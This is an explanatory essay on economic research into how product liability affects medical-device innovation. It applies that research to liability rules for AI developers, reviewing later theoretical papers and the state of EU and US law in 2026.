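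The damage did not spread to the defendants' other product categories, even closely related ones. The firms did not patent less during litigation and may have patented more, and a larger share of their patents mentioned safety or the correction of faults. They seem to have kept inventing but delayed launching new products. One likely reason is that an injured patient's lawyer may use a redesign as evidence that the old product was defective. Applications to sell new products fell soon after a case began and stayed low until it ended, whether it was long or short. This suggests that firms were waiting for the case to finish, not just taking time to develop a safer design.

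Products introduced during and after litigation had fewer reported problems, and a smaller share of the reports involved injury or death. Galasso and Luo take this as a sign that the products were safer, but they had no data on how many patients used each one. A product that sells badly after a scandal will also generate fewer reports, and doctors may avoid using it on their sickest patients. The increase in safety patents does not depend on how the products were used, but it measures efforts to improve safety rather than whether products became safer.

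The 40 percent figure is hard to interpret because lawsuits do not arise at random. A firm may have lost interest in a troubled product before patients began to sue. Galasso and Luo adjusted for reported injuries and found that recalls did not explain the decline. But when they compared each product with the firm's most similar products in the same year, the estimated effect halved and was only marginally significant. They therefore looked for outside events that made lawsuits more or less likely.

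Galasso and Luo studied an FDA record-keeping programme that few people knew about. Device manufacturers must report injuries and malfunctions, and the agency normally puts these reports in a public database, where lawyers search for potential cases. Between 1999 and 2019, it let makers of about 100 types of device file many of their reports in summary form in a separate, unpublished database. That database had received 5.8 million reports by the time the programme ended, a few months after Kaiser Health News revealed it. Products with more public reports were more likely to face litigation, while additional hidden reports made no difference. Galasso and Luo used the hidden reports as an instrumental variable. Because firms had some choice about where to report, the two economists also ran a version of the analysis based on whether a firm was likely to have known about the programme.

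The other event was *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a 2008 Supreme Court case about federal preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law. The court held that patients could not bring state injury claims over the design of a device that had passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. The ruling did not protect devices that enter the market through an easier route, which requires only that a manufacturer show its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Litigation over devices with premarket approval fell relative to litigation over high-risk devices that had taken the easier route. Galasso and Luo used this difference as a second source of variation in lawsuits.

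Both checks suggest fewer new products during litigation, but the estimates are too large to be credible. They imply that a lawsuit lowers the yearly chance of a new application by 109 to 353 percentage points, although the largest possible fall is 100. Galasso and Luo take the large estimates as a sign that their main comparison may understate the effect. However, the margins of error are so wide that the checks support the direction of the effect but provide little evidence of its size.

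Each check also works only if the event affects new products solely through lawsuits. Public injury reports can discourage doctors from using a device even if nobody sues, and *Riegel* made future lawsuits less likely for firms that had never been sued.

### Why liability can have opposite effects

These findings are compatible because the effect of liability depends on who bears the risk and what they can do about it. A surgeon who fears a claim can buy a safer tool, and a scanner company can lower the radiation dose. DuPont could not redesign a jaw joint that another company made, or easily tell careful customers from careless ones, so the only practical way to reduce its risk was to stop selling. The economists Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier (2005) argued that holding suppliers liable for a bankrupt producer's debts works well when suppliers know which producers are dangerous and can charge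 them more. When suppliers don't know this, safe producers suffer along with dangerous ones.

Profit matters too. Vaccine makers left the American market in the 1970s and 1980s even though they made the product themselves, probably because they earned too little from vaccines to justify the legal risk. Congress responded in 1986 by limiting their liability and setting up a fund to compensate people injured by certain vaccines.

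The study of mass lawsuits does not contradict the study of malpractice caps, because the first concerns firms already facing lawsuits and the second concerns the prospect of being sued. That prospect can encourage a firm to invest in safety because an actual lawsuit is costly. A law that spared defendants all of that cost would also weaken the incentive for everyone else. Galasso and Luo conclude that American product liability does not, in general, substantially reduce innovation, and they suggest shortening mass lawsuits so that new products return sooner.

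For medical devices, the evidence supports that conclusion better than it supports Porter's. The evidence is weaker for the whole economy, since only Viscusi and Moore's correlations cover many industries. Porter compared the United States with other countries, while Galasso and Luo mostly compared groups of American inventors, firms or technologies with one another. Their comparisons would not show whether the legal system slowed all of these groups equally.

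Liability may also discourage products whose dangers nobody understands yet. In an experiment by Viscusi (1999), judges preferred older products with familiar hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. A firm that expects this treatment in court might improve an existing device instead of developing an unfamiliar one. It could still file as many patents as before, so researchers who only count patents would miss the loss.

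## How did he come to AI liability, and what does he say about it?

Galasso does not seem to have published an account of why he turned to artificial intelligence, so any explanation is an inference from documents and their dates. In October 2016 he and Luo circulated their working paper on tort reform, which was about doctors and medical devices. In September 2017 three of his University of Toronto colleagues, Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, ran the NBER's first conference on the economics of AI, in Toronto. They invited about 30 leading economists to map out research for the next 20 years. The resulting book, published in 2019, includes a chapter by Galasso and Luo on robots and tort liability.

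Galasso probably did not present anything at the conference. The programme, NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), has no session on liability and lists neither him nor Luo as a speaker or discussant. It does list his thesis adviser, Andrea Prat, and his co-authors Iain Cockburn and Matthew Mitchell. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb write in their *Introduction* to the book that a few chapters were not presented in Toronto but took up ideas from the general discussion. They do not name those chapters, but this is presumably one of them. The editors may have wanted a chapter on liability and known that a colleague had just finished a study of it.

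The chapter also discusses two steps lawmakers took in 2017. The European Parliament called for rules on liability for robots in February, and the US House of Representatives passed a bill on self-driving cars in September.

### A model of risky and safe inventions

In *Punishing Robots*, Galasso and Luo (2019) begin with a simpler version of their model of doctors' choices, in which a firm decides how hard to work on a new product. Each product *i* has an expected profit, *b*ᵢ, and a probability of injuring someone, *r*ᵢ, both between 0 and 1. The firm expects an injury to cost it *H*, which combines the chance of a lawsuit with the cost of fighting one, including staff time and lost reputation. The firm therefore expects to earn *b*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ*H* from a product.

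The firm already sells an old product, O, and can try to develop a new one, N. If it puts in effort *x*, it succeeds with probability *x* and spends *x*²/2 on research. Otherwise, it keeps selling the old product. It chooses *x* to maximise

*x*(*b*N − *r*N*H*) + (1 − *x*)(*b*O − *r*O*H*) − *x*²/2

A little more effort brings the firm closer to the difference in profit between the two products, and costs *x* at the margin. The best choice sets the two equal:

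*x*\* = *b*N − *b*O + (*r*O − *r*N)*H*

Suppose the old product has a profit of 0.3 and a risk of 0.2. A riskier invention has a profit of 0.6 and a risk of 0.4. If *H* rises from 0.5 to 1, the firm's effort on this invention falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and at 1.5 the firm gives up on it. A safer invention has a profit of 0.35 and a risk of 0.05. Raising *H* from 0.5 to 1 increases the firm's effort on the safer invention from 0.125 to 0.2. More liability thus changes which products the firm tries to invent, and total innovation can rise or fall. A very profitable invention is worth some effort under almost any liability rule, unless it is extremely dangerous.

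The firm in this model can't do what DuPont did and leave the market. It also expects to pay whatever it owes, an assumption that matters for very large accidents. Galasso and Luo consider only how liability affects innovation, not whether society as a whole gains from liability.

### Who should carry the risk?

Most of the chapter is a list of questions for other economists, with arguments on each side and no new data. Its examples are mainly machines that can physically hurt people, such as self-driving cars and surgical robots.

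Galasso and Luo expect producers to bear more of the liability as machines do more by themselves, because users will be less able to prevent accidents. The operator of a driverless fleet, for instance, has the data to spot a hazard and warn its cars at once. But many systems go through a stage when a person still has to supervise them, and people are bad at paying attention when they have little to do. American investigators blamed a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 partly on a driver who relied too much on the automation. As long as producers can't watch every user, Galasso and Luo want users to bear enough liability that they take care and get proper training. Users who may have to pay for accidents will also look for machines that are safer and easier to learn.

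In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh study the same choice for AI systems that produce false statements. In their model, making the operator liable can be worthwhile only if it leads the operator to monitor the system, and the best rule may change as the technology develops.

Galasso and Luo also ask whether a federal agency should approve AI products in advance and protect approved ones from state injury claims. Firms would then know the rules before they invested, and would not face different ones in every state. In September 2017, fewer than half the states explicitly allowed any testing of self-driving cars. However, an agency might write its rules before anyone understood the technology, and then find them hard to change. Firms would be much more certain of the protection if Congress stated it explicitly instead of leaving courts to infer it. In 2008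 the Supreme Court shielded makers of medical devices that had passed the strictest federal review, but a year later it refused to shield a drug maker from a claim under Vermont law.

American law generally protects a company that sells a component, unless the component is defective or the way it was built into the product caused the harm. DuPont had this protection and still spent ten years in court. Galasso and Luo ask when suppliers of AI components should get an exemption like the one Congress gave to suppliers of implant materials in 1998. Such an exemption could change how firms organise themselves. It discourages suppliers from starting to make final products, because it covers only companies with no part in making them. Firms might also build products from separate modules to keep the blame for a fault in one place.

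Liability also affects large and small firms differently. Injured people may prefer to sue companies with plenty of cash, but those companies can survive a lawsuit more easily and can promise to cover their suppliers' losses. Small firms could buy insurance, but insurers need a record of past accidents to set prices, which a new technology doesn't have. High premiums could keep small firms out of the industry.

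Disputes tend to settle sooner when both sides know what happened, and AI systems can record what they do. Galasso and Luo suggest that manufacturers may want to design these records to speed up settlements, and that the law could require it if they don't. This works only if courts can interpret the data and nobody tampers with it.

Galasso and Luo's last question concerns intellectual property. A firm has more reason to invest in a safety feature when rivals can't copy it. But if one company's accident frightens buyers away from every similar product, a large firm may do better by giving the feature to its competitors. They also expect dividing damages between a first inventor and those who build on the invention to involve trade-offs like those in dividing patent rights. That would connect Galasso's work on patents with his work on liability, though he and Luo do not develop the idea.

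### Incident reports and narrow exemptions

Galasso and Luo gave more definite advice, based on the CT scanner study, in their 2021 article for Brookings. They want a system for reporting and assessing dangers that nobody foresaw when a product went on sale. These might include new kinds of misuse, unexpected interactions between machines, or new behaviour in software that keeps learning. They cite the existing systems for medical devices, drugs, railways and airlines, which require companies to report failures and accidents to a central agency. Agencies would draw general lessons from the reports and use them to judge later products.

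A reporting system can also discourage honesty. In their later study of mass lawsuits, Galasso and Luo found that devices with more public injury reports were more likely to lead to lawsuits. An AI company that expects the same might avoid looking for problems. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of liability discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks that outsiders can't easily find. Ramakrishnan concludes that government or neutral experts must check the developers' work in advance.

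The Brookings article's other main recommendation is about suppliers. Galasso and Luo expected many data and software providers to be large companies serving many industries. Such a company might refuse to supply the riskiest uses, including some that are very valuable to society. Their example of a remedy is the 1998 exemption for suppliers of implant materials. Courts already had rules to protect innocent suppliers, but the new law let suppliers ask for early dismissal, which could save them much of the cost of a case.

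They recommend exemptions only in narrow circumstances, because an exempt supplier has no reason to charge careless customers more or turn them away. They think it better to make a supplier pay whatever a bankrupt producer cannot if the supplier can tell which customers are dangerous. They apply the same reasoning to online platforms and to companies that combine other firms' components.

### Are AI developers like polymer suppliers?

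The chapter and the article came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Neither deals with companies that sell one general-purpose model for thousands of uses, so applying the implant study to such companies goes beyond what Galasso and Luo wrote. Work in other areas has started to cite the study, including *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), which is about how insurance could widen access to legal help.

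The comparison fits well in some respects. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic sells much the same model to hospitals, law firms and software companies, and knows little about many of the products they build with it. Many of its customers are small enough that one large judgment could bankrupt them, leaving the developer as the only defendant worth suing. If medical uses brought in little revenue and a lot of legal risk, the developer could ban them, as DuPont stopped selling to implant makers.

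But DuPont sold a raw material and had no practical way to track what happened to it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, block dangerous requests and cut off a customer. By Galasso and Luo's reasoning, this makes the developer a better candidate for liability than DuPont was. A developer that lets anyone download its model gives up most of this control, so it is more like a supplier of materials.

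The 1998 exemption also does not cover suppliers that help design the product. Developers train their models to behave in particular ways, and many harms would come from that behaviour. When a developer sells its own chatbot to the public, it is the final manufacturer, so the comparison with DuPont does not apply.

Medical devices also cause physical injuries, which courts are used to handling. With pure software, it is often hard to prove that the product caused a real-world harm or to say what level of care the developer owes, and software companies disclaim liability in their contracts, as Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* explains. In the 2019 model, *H* would then be close to zero even for a dangerous product, and a modest change in the law would have little effect on what firms invent.

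Another difference is who gets hurt. Hospitals wanted safer scanners because the victims were their own patients. But if hackers use an AI model to attack a company that never bought it, the model's customers have much less reason to demand a safer version. Galasso and Luo partly anticipated this in 2019, when they noted that contracts and insurance would probably do less to control risk where a new technology harms outsiders.

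The model also works poorly for disasters. DuPont could afford to defend itself against the implant lawsuits, but no company could compensate the families of a million people killed in an accident. A firm can't pay more than it has, so once an accident is bad enough to bankrupt it, making the accident ten times worse doesn't increase *H*.

### Strict liability or fewer lawsuits?

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way to deal with losses of that size in his 2024 essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, written during a debate over an AI safety bill in California. At the time, people harmed by AI would mainly sue the developer for negligence, which meant proving that it had failed to take reasonable care. Weil argues that a developer could meet this standard by following normal industry practice, even if it knew that its safeguards were likely to fail. He would instead apply strict liability, under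 which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American law already applies strict liability to blasting with dynamite and keeping wild animals.

Some disasters would cause more harm than a company could pay for. To account for them, Weil would add punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose the most a company could pay in one case is $10 billion. If there were 1,000 of these near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could account for a $10 trillion loss. With only ten near misses, they could account for $100 billion. Weil accepts that liability will not prevent the worst outcomes if near misses are rare. He also thinks it will do little to encourage safety research that benefits every developer.

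Weil doubts that strict liability would hold back useful AI, because customers would pay enough to cover the legal cost of a product whose benefits exceeded its risks. The implant study is evidence against this, since suppliers earned so little from implants that they left the market, even though implants were worth a great deal to patients. Ramakrishnan makes a related point in a qualified defence of negligence, which takes more account than strict liability does of the benefits that a risky activity brings to people who don't pay for it.

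Galasso and Luo's findings also support Weil's argument. Inventors patented fewer medical devices after states capped malpractice damages, which suggests that the prospect of liability can encourage safer technology. But Galasso and Luo didn't compare strict liability with negligence, or test punitive damages, in any of their device studies.

The R Street Institute's *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* argues against relying on the courts. Lawsuits take years, and by the time they produce a clear rule the technology may have changed. When several companies have worked on one AI product, nobody can predict which of them a court will blame. The institute argues that firms will respond with overly cautious designs, and that only large companies will be able to afford the legal bills. It would rely more on industry standards, testing and incident reporting, while keeping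 liability for defective systems that cause tangible injuries.

Some of this matches the medical evidence. Mass lawsuits over devices were slow and delayed new products, suppliers of implant materials feared being blamed for other companies' products, and scanner makers improved safety without being held liable. However, Galasso and Luo conclude that product liability does not generally cause a large fall in innovation, while the R Street Institute describes harm to innovation as a feature of the whole system. The scanner improvements also depended on newspapers exposing the danger and on hospitals caring about their patients. Markets may not respond the same way when an AI company can keep a problem quiet or when the victims are strangers to its customers.

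### How much liability is best?

Two economists have used theory to ask how much liability would be best for particular kinds of AI. Their papers are separate from Galasso's work and do not test his findings.

In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) considers AI that helps both attackers and defenders. For example, a bank and a hacker both use it to search the bank's software for flaws. The bank fixes the flaws it finds, but the hacker needs only one to break in. Giving the bank early access to the AI lets it make repairs first, and liability makes it work harder at them. But the hacker expects the repairs and hurries, so the bank's extra spending can exceed the harm it prevents. Partial liability may then be better than full liability. A longer head start favours higher liability but makes other users wait.

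In a second paper, Gans asks how much liability the AI provider should bear. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026), a higher price for AI makes attackers and defenders put in less effort without changing the odds of a successful attack, which saves the defender money. But it also drives away people with productive uses for the AI, and victims who expect compensation defend themselves less. If the law requires every provider to install safeguards, liability becomes redundant.

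In *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, Chan (2026) studies AI that acts as a doctor and finds that the best liability rule depends mostly on what can be proved from the medical record. Suppose a patient gets worse after the AI prescribes a drug. The AI may have made a mistake, the patient may not have taken the drug, or the disease may have progressed anyway. If the record can be used to separate these causes, the law can penalize the AI's errors without rewarding careless patients. If it can't, the payments that deter the AI's errors also protect patients who ignore its advice. Depending on the record, the best rule may be no liability, strict liability or something in between.

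Gans argues for limiting liability because of how attackers and victims react to it, while Chan's argument rests on what a court can find out. Chan's result also complicates the 2019 suggestion that manufacturers design their own records, because a developer could choose a design that protects the developer in court. In *Optimal Liability Design for Medical AI*, Mao, Huang and Shen reach a simpler answer for doctors who use AI, finding that a single level of liability can work best even when doctors differ in skill and the regulator can't tell them apart.

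### The law in December 2026

The European Union first approached AI through liability. After the 2017 resolution, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but later withdrew it. Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability* describes a shift towards rules that companies must meet before any harm occurs. The EU has also revised its Product Liability Directive to include software, and the new rules cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026. De Boiscuillé (2026), in *New product liability in the Age of AI*, argues that the revision brings AI within product liability but can still compensate victims only to a limited extent. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports renewed calls for a separate law on AI liability.

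In the United States, ordinary tort law still governs most injuries from AI. According to Ramakrishnan, state and federal courts have started to hear the first major batch of tort suits over general-purpose models, against companies including OpenAI and Character Technologies. Some plaintiffs are parents of teenagers who took their own lives after using AI extensively, and they allege that it made a mental health crisis worse. These suits target companies that sell their own chatbots, so the closest parallel in Galasso's research is the study of mass lawsuits against device manufacturers.

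Legislatures have also begun to consider and pass laws that change AI developers' liability, mostly with harms of this kind in mind. One bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would make developers liable for failing to meet standards that the R Street Institute considers too vague.
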